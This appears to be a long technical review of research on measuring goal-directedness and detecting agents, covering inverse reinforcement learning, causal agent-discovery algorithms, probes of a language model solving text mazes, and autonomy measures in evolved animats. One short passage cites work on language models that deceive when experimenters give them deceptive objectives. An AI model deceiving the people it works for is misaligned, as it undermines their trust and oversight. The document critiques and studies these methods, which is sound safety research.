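Inverse reinforcement learning has had this difficulty from the beginning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two forms of it. Some utility functions differ only in their units or by a constant, and no experiment can or needs to separate them. Others happen to produce the same behavior in the environment where the agent was observed, as the tug's two possible goals did while the south quay was closed. In the paper's example,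 an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a little value on square y, which lies on the way.

In the second case, Amin and Singh move the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent goes to y and stays there, y must have some value to it. How much depends on how steeply the agent discounts later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20%, y must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21%, of x. Observing the agent in more mazes narrows the range further.

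If the experimenter can change the environment freely, a few experiments are enough to find the value of every square. Amin and Singh pair up the squares and let the agent either stay on a square or switch to its partner, which reveals its preference. The preferred squares go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best one remains, and the worst is found in the same way. The agent then chooses between staying on another square and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives that square's value, and this can be done for all squares at once. For 100 squares and an accuracy of 1%, the whole procedure takes about 20 experiments.

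Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version, in which the experimenter can only build walls in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. They placed a reward of 10 on one random square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest, and measured the largest error in the inferred reward on any square. The best of at least a thousand attempts with a single maze had an error above 5, which is worse than guessing 5 for every square. Amin and Singh report that observing the agent in several well-chosen mazes works better.

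Their guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the agent acts optimally in every new environment, its reward stays attached to the same squares, and the observer knows how each environment works. A CliffWorld policy doesn't meet the first condition, because its table of moves stays the same when someone moves the goal. The experimenter would have to test the planner that computed the table, while that planner still contains the reward.

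### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard criticize MEG with a series of thought experiments in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every route is then equally good, so wandering at random is optimal. They conclude that the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

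MacDermott and colleagues prove a proposition that covers this case: if a system's decisions can't affect a utility function, its score for that function is zero. All policies then have the same average utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is uniform guessing. Since the score measures how much better than uniform guessing a policy predicts the system's decisions, it is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available here, so the mouse is no less goal-directed than any other mouse could be. Their reply misses the point of an absolute scale, on which zero means no evidence. But it does expose a limitation of the measure, which gives the same zero score to a mouse that searches every corner for cheese and a mouse that doesn't care. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of goal-directedness.

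The proposition also covers a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, as Rajcic and Søgaard concede. They are less sure that it covers a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The proposition refers to the causal graph, and one could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate even though that fate never changes. However, the proof needs only equal average utility for all policies, which holds with or without the arrow, so the mouse scores zero, as the stone does. If the mouse also cared how soon it reached the black hole, its moves would affect its utility and it could score above zero, as it should.

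Rajcic and Søgaard suggest another remedy, a measure that separates motivation from ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) compare a system's performance with the best it could achieve by fully using its capabilities, which they measure separately. A score of 1 means the system does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A clumsy builder can be fully goal-directed and still build a poor tower. The measure doesn't help much with the stone, because its best performance is the same as its random performance, so 0 and 1 would stand for the same result.

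MacDermott and colleagues' propositions don't cover two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal graph then contains a loop, and that the work needed to solve the resulting game grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The loop arises in their example because the mice decide simultaneously and yet observe each other's decisions. It disappears if each mouse responds only to the other's previous move. Because the designer of a simulation knows how the second mouse behaves, they can also treat it as part of the first mouse's environment, which makes the score computable. The difficulty remains when the behavior of both mice is unknown or when they keep adapting to each other.

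The most serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or only to claim it. One can always add to the description of a goal another condition that has held so far, and MEG can't choose between the two descriptions if they predict the same behaviour. CliffWorld has a small example of this, where the planted goal is four squares but the nearest ones fit better as the goal. Amin and Singh would respond by building an environment where the added condition fails, for example by replacing the cheese with a fresh piece. This works for any two descriptions that somebody has thought of, but there are infinitely many possible descriptions.

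### Policies sorted by how they were made

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and say that larger problems may be intractable. Xu and Rivera replace the calculation with a trained classifier. They generate policies in three ways: by choosing moves at random, by optimising a random reward that covers every transition, and by optimising one that covers only a few. They regard the last kind as the most goal-directed, since a system with few rewards has to plan further ahead. A policy's score is the probability of getting it from one procedure divided by the probability of getting it from another. If the classifier gives a 90% chance that a policy came from optimising a reward and a 10% chance that it came from random moves, the score is 9.

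In the 10,000 small decision problems, the most useful clue for separating optimal policies from random ones was how often a policy stays where it is. The same set of clues didn't separate policies with few rewards from those with many.

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But the classifiers' rating of a policy stayed about the same when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of its actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and when they swapped every action for its opposite, so that the taxi drove south instead of north. The classifiers had apparently learned to measure how often the taxi stays in place. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive and list the failed test.

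Their last experiment uses LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with feedback on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier using the copies' internal activations identified which kind of training a copy had received with over 70% accuracy. The result also held for copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems.

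That is good evidence that sparse feedback leaves a trace in a model, but much weaker evidence about goals, because the only ground truth is the training method. Nobody had shown that the copies trained with sparse feedback pursue goals more than the others do. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that one can't assume a certain kind of training makes policies goal-directed when this is the hypothesis under test.

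Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal states reveal goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then used separate classifiers to try to identify the task from the raw weights, which they did no better than chance. This shows that the same task can produce very different weights, but activations, which Xu and Rivera used, may be easier to interpret.

### A language model with written instructions

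*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's behaviour and its internals. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, mazes in text form and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole maze and chose one move at a time. The mazes had between 7 and 15 squares per side and ranged from open floors to narrow corridors. The researchers used ten mazes for each combination of size and layout and ran the model ten times in each maze.

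The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. These results are roughly what one would expect from a system that pursues the goal square with limited ability.

The ground truth here differs in kind from that of the other tests. Arghal and colleagues know which goal they wrote into the instructions, but not whether the model pursues it. One variant of the maze tests this by including a key but no door, so the key is useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another variant, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model picked up a useless key on one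 of them in 67% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this competes with the instructed goal. The instructions could explain the behavior more simply. They describe at length how keys open doors and stress that the agent must get the key first, so a model that applied this rule carelessly would also head for the key. Another reason the 67% figure is hard to interpret is that the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same path when there was no key on it.

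Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, to test how the model represents the maze. The best probe was right for about 70% of squares or slightly more, and it located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average. They then computed the optimal moves on this decoded map. Of the model's moves that were suboptimal in the real maze, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate representation of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

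This conclusion needs a comparison with maps containing random errors, which the paper doesn't make. Any slightly wrong map will make some wrong moves count as right by chance, and the comparison would show how many. The model's moves also fit the real maze better than the decoded map. Averaged over the maze sizes, about 87% were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the model were acting on the decoded map, we would expect the reverse. The paper attributes the shortfall to its method of picking a single position each for the agent and the goal, which may be right. Allowing several candidate positions raises the figure, but it also gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

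The probes also found some evidence of planning. After the model had reasoned about a maze, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, a probe could predict the next move only 41.5% of the time, but it predicted sequences of five or more moves better than a probe used afterward. It got five-move sequences entirely right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

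A probe can show that activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all layers did, but this is close to giving the model a different maze to read, so it remains unproven that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

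Amin and Singh's method wouldn't settle which goal the model pursues either, because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a language model is unlikely to act optimally or generalise perfectly to new environments. A more direct test would be to change the instructions while keeping the mazes. MacDermott and colleagues note that for a system that receives its task as an input, the utility function has to take the instruction into account. If the model went to the key when told to fetch it, and avoided the goal square when told to stay away, its behaviour would show that it follows the instruction. All the mazes in this experiment had the same instructed destination, so a model that followed the text would have made the same moves as one that headed for any square marked as a goal.

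## A mouse on ice and the discovery of agents by intervention

The triangle and CliffWorld tests measure how well a goal predicts a system's existing policy. Kenton and colleagues instead change the consequences of the system's actions and check whether its policy changes too. They turn this idea into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 draws a causal graph from the results of experiments, and Algorithm 2 identifies the agents and their goals from the graph.

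### Moving the cheese

Their main example is a row of three squares with a mouse in the middle. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise. The chance of cheese for each choice is

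P(cheese | right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two results trade places and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse slips three times in four. In general, if p is the probability that the mouse lands where it wanted to and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, choosing right beats choosing left by

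(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

This advantage is 0.4 at the start. The best choice changes only when p or q crosses one half, so an experiment that changes them too little can miss the agent. With p lowered to 0.6, the advantage is still 0.16, so the mouse still goes right and seems not to respond to the ice. Kenton and colleagues write in their summary that the mouse will adapt if it knows the ice has become more slippery, but this is true only if the mouse now slips more often than not.

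Three object-level variables describe what happens in one trial: the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and whether it gets the cheese, U. Each has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that produces it. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for D, the slipperiness of the ice for X, and the usual placement of the cheese for U. A causal model that includes both levels is called a mechanised causal model.

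Moving the cheese in a single trial sets an object-level variable. Moving it in every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse has a chance to adapt only in this second case. Kenton and colleagues measure its new policy once the learning has settled, though they note that an exact measurement would take infinitely many trials.

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, although the mouse presumably has no interest in ice. To find out what it values for its own sake, the experimenter cuts causal links. The link from position to cheese can be cut by giving the mouse cheese in nine trials out of ten wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice because its position makes no difference, so it valued the position only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in this model, so it has no such link to cut. If a machine carries the mouse left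 or right at random, whatever it chooses, the mouse also stops responding to where the cheese is, because its choice can't affect whether it gets any.

An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal edge if V's mechanism still responds to W's when W no longer affects anything, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy is terminal, but the arrow from the ice's mechanism to the policy isn't.

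### From experiments to a list of agents

Algorithm 1 goes through every ordered pair of variables, on both levels. It holds all the other variables fixed, varies the first of the pair, and draws an arrow to the second if the second ever changes. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs, and seven of them get an arrow. These arrows run from D to X, from X to U, from each mechanism to its own variable, and from the ice's and the cheese's mechanisms to the mouse's policy. The algorithm then applies the two cuts to each arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal edges.

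Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. If a terminal edge runs from W's mechanism to V's, the algorithm labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all other variables chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. In the three-square grid, this gives one agent, whose decision is D and whose utility is U. Kenton and colleagues call the result a game graph.

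One of their examples shows why the second cut is needed. A recommender system chooses content to maximise the clicks that a model of each user predicts. If engineers fitted this model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change its predictions. The predictor's mechanism therefore responds to another mechanism, as a decision's would. But it would respond in the same way if nobody used the predictions, so the edge between the two mechanisms isn't terminal and Algorithm 2 doesn't mistake the predictor for an agent. The graph also shows that the recommender's policy depends, through the predictor, on how the content changes people's opinions. Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, and other colleagues had earlier judged this design safe using a graph without mechanisms. They probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, but the older graph fits both kinds.

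In the discussion of the summary, Zachary Kenton guessed that the method's running time grows as N² for N variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but for each pair the algorithm may have to try every combination of values of the other variables. Suppose the mechanisms in the mouse example can only be deterministic rules, with two possible rules for the mouse and four each for the ice and the cheese. Trying every combination of values of the other five variables, for each of the six variables in turn, then takes up to 640 different experiments. The invented harbour has sixteen columns and sixteen mechanisms, so it would take up to 69 billion experiments even if each column and mechanism had only two possible values. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist, but these usually require further assumptions.

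### Five assumptions

Theorem 1 states that if a system satisfies five assumptions, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns its true game graph. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with at least one decision that leads to a utility, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter sets, every agent makes the best choice in every situation, given that the others do too.
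3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

Kenton and colleagues consider Assumption 1 the restrictive one and give two examples of how Algorithm 2 fails without it. In one, it merges a human and a robot assistant that share a utility into a single agent. In the other, it misses an agent. A similar case is a diner who tips after the meal and tips more for good service. The tip comes too late to improve the meal, though a reputation for tipping generously can improve it. The algorithm would identify the waiter as an agent but treat the diner's tip as part of the environment.

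The theorem that the algorithms find all the decisions and nothing else seems to depend more on Assumption 4 than on the experiments. Algorithm 2 calls a variable a decision exactly when its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and Assumption 4 says that only decisions have such edges. The claim that the algorithms find nothing else is therefore assumed, and the experiments contribute nothing to it.

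Algorithm 2 can mistake a ball in a bowl for an agent if the modeller uses two object-level variables, the place where the ball comes to rest and its height there. The mechanism of the height is the shape of the bowl, and reshaping the bowl changes where the ball rests. This response passes the first test because the height has no further effects. For the second test, the modeller cuts the link from place to height by making the surface flat. Raising or lowering a flat surface doesn't change where the ball rests, so the response passes this test too. The algorithm then reports an agent that chooses where to rest so as to be as low as possible.

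Assumption 4 rules this case out, but only because we already know that the ball isn't an agent. A modeller could probably avoid the mistake by including the shape of the bowl as an object-level variable, since the shape would then act on the ball like any other cause. But the algorithms don't require the modeller to include it.

Kenton and colleagues present Assumption 4 as a weak form of a common principle in causal modelling, that mechanisms don't respond to one another. Their example is that temperature depends on altitude by the same law in every country. This is reasonable for a law of nature but less so for anything that settles into an equilibrium, because a coarse description of such a system easily looks like optimisation.

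Assumption 3 also affects the result. When a machine moves the mouse at random, all the mouse's choices are equally good, and a mouse that breaks ties consistently will ignore the cheese. A real mouse might keep turning towards the side where the cheese usually is. Its policy would then still respond to the cheese after the second cut, so Algorithm 1 would remove the terminal label and the mouse would no longer count as an agent.

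Without the assumptions, Kenton and colleagues claim only that Algorithm 2 finds a decision under four conditions, and they concede that it may produce false positives. The model must include the utility or a variable on the path to it, that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, the experiments must change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to the change. A mouse that doesn't adapt may therefore not be an agent, or it may be an agent that didn't notice the cheese had moved.

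### Thermostats, frozen policies and reflexes

By this definition, an installed thermostat isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because only the designers would respond to a heater that cools the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. A frozen policy that learned to go left for cheese will still go left after the cheese has moved. Retraining it in the new world would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the policy generally isn't.

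This excludes systems that many people would call agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes two programs trained to fetch a reward pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Program A trained only in mazes where the type of floor, sand or grass, indicated the pill's location. Program B trained on all combinations of floor and location. In mazes where the floor indicated the location, both programs reached the pill about 99% of the time. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, A reached it only about half the time, because it used the floor type to choose which way to turn. B still reached it 99.6% of the time.

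B seems to pursue the pill, whereas A only looked as if it did. But B's policy is a fixed mapping from what it sees to what it does, and moving the pill changes what B sees but not the mapping. To count as an agent by itself, B would have to adjust its policy if, for example, someone reversed its controls.

The network might learn within an episode even with fixed weights, since the programs had an internal memory. Whether such learning changes the policy depends on what we call the policy. If the policy is the rule that maps all the network's observations so far to its next move, learning leaves it unchanged and the network isn't an agent. The network may be an agent if we instead define the policy as the pattern of behaviour it has developed by that point, because learning changes that pattern. The same question arises for language models that adapt to an unexpected change in the middle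 of a task. The modeller has to decide which variables are mechanisms before the definition can settle it.

Ryan Carey raised this difficulty in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary. He argued that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and he asked whether a spinal reflex does. He doubted that such questions have right or wrong answers, and concluded that the paper shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to do it. Everitt replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. On this view, almost everything that selection or design has shaped belongs to some agent, and the test's result depends on how long the experimenter waits. Everitt seems to have seen the problem, because he also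 wanted to define "proper agents", such as humans, which adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them, though he described his ideas on this as half-developed.

The distinction has come up again in research on deception by language models. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. When experimenters give a model a deceptive objective and it deceives, that objective is enough to explain the behaviour. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour establishes a model's own agency.

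The choice of variables matters even in systems where nothing learns. Kenton and colleagues give an example whose variables are the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
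| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

They find all three descriptions reasonable, since someone did decide to make a thermometer of a certain kind. For a test, this means that ground truth such as "the thermometer is not a decision" is incomplete unless it lists the variables and specifies whether the experiment includes the design or training process. In a simulation, the designer could learn the answers for both cases in advance by moving the cheese once with the network frozen and once with training switched on.

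### Known diagrams and missing data

In their worked examples, including the mouse, Kenton and colleagues start from a system whose structure they know, work out what its agents would do under each intervention, and conclude what their algorithms would return. They didn't run the algorithms on sampled data. In one of the other examples, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no variable is a decision. The algorithms correctly find no agent, but this is a weaker negative control than the ball in the bowl would have been, because they specified that no mechanism responds to any other.

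Their paper nevertheless announces the "first causal discovery algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data". Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, add that the algorithm needs a given set of variables and certain assumptions. Everitt went further in the forum discussion, saying that the work's value was mainly conceptual and that whether practical algorithms existed was almost irrelevant to it. This is a fair defence of the definition, and the recommender example supports it, but it also means that nobody has measured how often the detector is right.

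Algorithm 1 would need changes before it could run on data, because it compares exact probabilities and draws an arrow if they differ at all. If two experiments each consist of 100 runs and the true probability of some event is one half in both, the two counts will be equal only about 6% of the time, so the algorithm as written would draw arrows nearly everywhere. A statistical test would help, but the algorithm omits an arrow only if it finds no difference in any of many comparisons. With 64 comparisons, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would draw a false arrow 47% of the time. A simulator can avoid some of this noise if, like that of Déletang and colleagues, it can repeat a run with the same random numbers and change only one variable.

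In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov denies that they have a valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. He argues that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if an experimenter can't set it and sees it only through the variable it controls. He also points out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, which undermines the separation between single trials and lasting rules. His first objection is much weaker in a simulation, where the designer has written every mechanism and can rewrite it. The second still applies if the simulated agents learn quickly.

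The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the model includes. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the critic's goal is accurate prediction and the actor's goal is a high predicted reward. In a coarser model, they find a single agent whose goal is reward. Leventov also prefers a single agent. Kenton expects that merging variables can change the number of agents but not whether there are any, though he says he has no results on this.

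No one seems to have published a run of the two algorithms on simulated data, even in 2025 or 2026, although a three-square grid with a learning mouse would be easy to program. Some recent work comes close. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), simulated agents walk to places they want to visit and don't believe to be closed. A network learns to infer their preferences and beliefs from their paths, and the researchers then change one or the other to see which destination it predicts. But they supply the causal model themselves and train the network on the simulator's true answers, so the study tests whether a method can recover the preferences and beliefs of known agents, but not whether it could recognise an agent.

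*From Prediction to Self* (2026) includes a negative control that a test of the algorithms could borrow. In one group of small neural systems, the action depends on the system's internal state. In the control group, random noise with the same mean, variance and correlation over time replaces the action. The researchers measure how much better the system predicts its next observation when given its own action. Their definition of agency requires only that actions measurably affect what the system observes. A lighthouse lamp with a light sensor would probably meet this definition, but Kenton and colleagues would also require that the lamp turn differently if turning had different effects.

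### A leader and an imitator

Déletang and colleagues did run an experiment on sampled data, for the simpler problem of finding the direction of an arrow. Two programs, blue and red, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, picks its direction at random. The other, the imitator, makes the same move except in 10% of cases, when it picks at random. An analyst has to find out which one leads.

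Watching the two programs doesn't reveal which one leads, however long it continues. Whichever leads, they usually move together and occasionally apart, and each direction is equally common, so the probability that blue leads is still 0.500 after any observation. This limitation can also be proved for some cellular automata.

Pushing red to the left breaks the symmetry. If blue is the leader, it ignores the push and goes left half the time. If blue is the imitator, it goes left unless it makes a mistake. With e as the probability that the imitator moves the wrong way, Bayes' rule gives

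P(blue leads | blue goes left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − e)

P(blue leads | blue goes right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + e)

From 1,000 simulated runs, Déletang and colleagues obtain 0.361 for the first of these and 0.823 for the second. These numbers imply that e is about 0.11. An imitator that picks at random in 10% of cases should move the wrong way in only 5%, because half of its random moves match the leader's. The probabilities would then be 0.34 and 0.91. The simulated imitator therefore probably moved the wrong way in about 10% of cases, contrary to the description.

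A single push is fairly weak evidence, since an analyst who pushed red once and then guessed would be right about 70% of the time. If blue copied six pushes in a row, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 3%. Déletang and colleagues calculate what an analyst should believe after each response but don't report how often an analyst would identify the leader. They also supply the two candidate explanations, so the analyst only has to choose between them.

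The ground truth is unusually good because one program does copy the other, but it concerns influence rather than agency. The arrow from leader to imitator connects two object-level variables and belongs to the first step of Algorithm 1. Neither program is likely to be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The leader moves at random whatever the consequences. If someone reversed the imitator's controls and it still followed its rule, it would keep choosing the leader's direction and moving the opposite way.

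## Evolved block-catching agents and measures of autonomy

Two simulated mice can make the same moves in every situation even though their controllers are wired differently. A behavioural score, such as the one for CliffWorld, must be the same for both. Some researchers want a measure that can tell such mice apart because they care about autonomy, the degree to which a system controls itself. They have tested several measures on animats, simulated creatures with brains small enough for the experimenter to list every connection and state.

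### Two ways to catch a block

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved animats in a game that resembles Tetris. Blocks fall one at a time from a height of 36 squares and drift one square left or right at each step. The animat is three squares wide and moves along the bottom. In the simplest version, it should catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

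The animat's brain has at most eight binary units: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. A sensor is on when a block is directly above it, at any height. Only the large block can switch on both sensors at once, so the animat can identify it from a single reading. But it needs memory to tell which way a block is drifting.

The brains start without connections. In each generation, the program tests each of 100 animats on 128 blocks, copies the successful ones more often, and mutates the genes that encode the connections and the rule each unit follows. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 runs had produced an animat that made no mistakes. Seven of these animats have hidden units that connect to themselves but don't form loops with one another, while the other six have hidden units that influence each other in both directions.

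In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) compares one brain of each kind and argues that only the one with mutual influence is an entity with a boundary of its own. She calls the other "a cascade of switches", a description that leaves out the memory its self-connections give it. She also doubts that either animat has the goal of catching small blocks, although that goal perfectly describes what both do, and the program selected them for it. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, even animats with ten hidden units held only about 0.6 bits of information about features of the blocks beyond what their sensors showed. Albantakis considers mutual influence necessary but far from sufficient for a system to have goals of its own.

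The two kinds of animat are equally successful, but they don't behave identically. Among perfect animats from all generations, Albantakis and colleagues counted 44 patterns of behaviour for brains without mutual influence and 332 for brains with it. A difference in their scores on an internal measure could therefore come partly from how they move.

### Three measures on two small networks

The comparison is cleaner with two invented networks that behave identically. Each has a sensor, a motor, and two hidden units, A and B. In the network *keep*, B never changes, and A flips when the sensor is on and otherwise stays the same. In the network *swap*, A and B exchange states at every step, and the state moving from A to B flips if the sensor is on. In both networks, the motor is on whenever A and B differ. Exchanging their states doesn't affect whether they differ, so the motors always match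 if the networks start in the same state and receive the same inputs.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, measure how much a system's current state V reveals about its next state to someone who already knows the last m states of the environment E:

A_m = H(V_t | E_t−1, …, E_t−m) − H(V_t | V_t−1, E_t−1, …, E_t−m)

H is the average number of bits needed to record V_t when everything after the bar is known. Here the sensor can stand for the environment. Suppose the experimenter sets A and B to all four combinations equally often. Whatever the sensor reads, the next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, so the first term is 2 bits. The second term is 0, because the sensor and the current state together determine the next state. Both networks therefore score 2 bits. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) uses this causal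 version of the measure.

The original measure uses a recording instead. If both networks start with A and B off, and the sensor is on at random half the time, *keep* scores only 1 bit for m = 1, because B never leaves its starting state. *Swap* still scores 2 bits. But if m covers the whole recording, the sensor readings determine every state, so both scores fall to 0 and memory adds nothing to either score. Albantakis objects that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted altogether.

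Bertschinger and colleagues point out another problem that also occurs here. A's old state and the sensor jointly determine the state that A passes on, and if both are random, neither alone helps predict the result. The causal score still attributes this bit entirely to the network. They also warn that the measure assumes the boundary between system and environment is already given.

Integrated information, Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. To calculate it, researchers divide a set of units into two parts, replace the signals that cross the cut in one direction with noise, and measure how much information the units' current states lose about their past and next states. Φ is the smallest such loss across all possible cuts. In *keep*, no signals pass between A and B, so Φ is zero. In *swap*, cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next state a coin toss, and cutting the connection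 from B to A does the same to A's, so Φ is positive. The version of the theory used for the animats ignores single units because they can't be divided.

Causal tracing works backwards from an action. *What Caused What?* defines the strength of a cause as the information the effect gives about it that would be lost if the link between them were divided. Suppose the motor is on because A is on and B is off. Given only that the motor is on, this combination has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 when the motor's state is unknown, so its strength is log2(2), or 1 bit. A alone has no strength, since it is on half the time whether or not the motor is on. Going back another step also gives the same strengths for both networks.

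| Measure | *Keep* | *Swap* |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, with all states set equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Autonomy from the recording, m = 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Autonomy from the recording, full history | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Strength of the motor's immediate cause | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Integrated information | zero | positive |

The difference in the second row depends on B's starting state. If that state varied randomly from one recording to the next, *keep* would also score 2 bits. Only integrated information consistently separates the two networks. This matches the wiring diagram, in which A and B influence each other in only one of the networks.

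*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) describes a similar pair of networks, each with three noisy units. When all three units are on, both networks have the same probabilities for every next state. They also have the same expected free energy, about 0.57 bits. This score depends on how far the predicted states are from preferred ones and how ambiguous the observations are. Integrated information is about 0.49 bits for the network whose units form a single loop and zero for the other.

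### What made the animat move

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, applied causal tracing to evolved animats. They expected hidden units to contribute more when a task required more memory. They evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, the animats played the game with blocks of sizes 1 and 3. In the second, they played the same game with only one sensor. In the third, they had both sensors but had to catch blocks of sizes 1 and 4 and avoid blocks of sizes 2 and 3.

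One animat's move to the right shows how the method works. The left motor was off because a sensor and a hidden unit had both been on, a cause with a strength of 1.415 bits. The right motor was on because the same sensor had been on and two other hidden units had been off, a cause with a strength of 0.415 bits. The combined state of the two motors had the same cause as the right motor's state, also with a strength of 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divide each strength equally among the units in the cause. The hidden units get half of the first strength and two thirds of each of the other two, which is 1.26 of the 2.25 bits in total, or 56%.

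Seventeen steps later, the animat moved right again, but now its other sensor was among the causes. This sensor had always been connected to both motors but had played no part in the earlier move, so a wiring diagram alone couldn't have shown the difference.

The results for immediate causes only partly matched the expectation. Compared with the baseline, hidden units had a larger share in the animats with one sensor but contributed less causal strength in the harder game. Because the causes of each move involved more units in the harder game, Juel and colleagues suggest that this game mainly requires animats to take more context into account. They then traced chains of causes back up to 15 steps. In both harder conditions, the chains were stronger and lasted longer than in the baseline, as expected if memory matters. The hidden units' share was again higher only in the animats with one sensor.

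That larger share may be partly an artefact, because with one sensor, four of the five units that can cause a move are hidden, instead of four of six. If causes were picked at random from these units, the hidden share would rise from 67% to 80% even if the brain worked the same way. The main comparison also includes only the 11 one-sensor populations that got more than 80% of blocks right, while nearly all populations in the other conditions reached that level.

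The causal strengths add information that the diagrams lack, since they differed between conditions even where the density of connections to the motors hardly did. But the experimenters know only which games require more memory, not what percentage of a move should come from within the animat, so they can't tell how accurate a measured share of 56% is.

### Ninety-seven agents on a path

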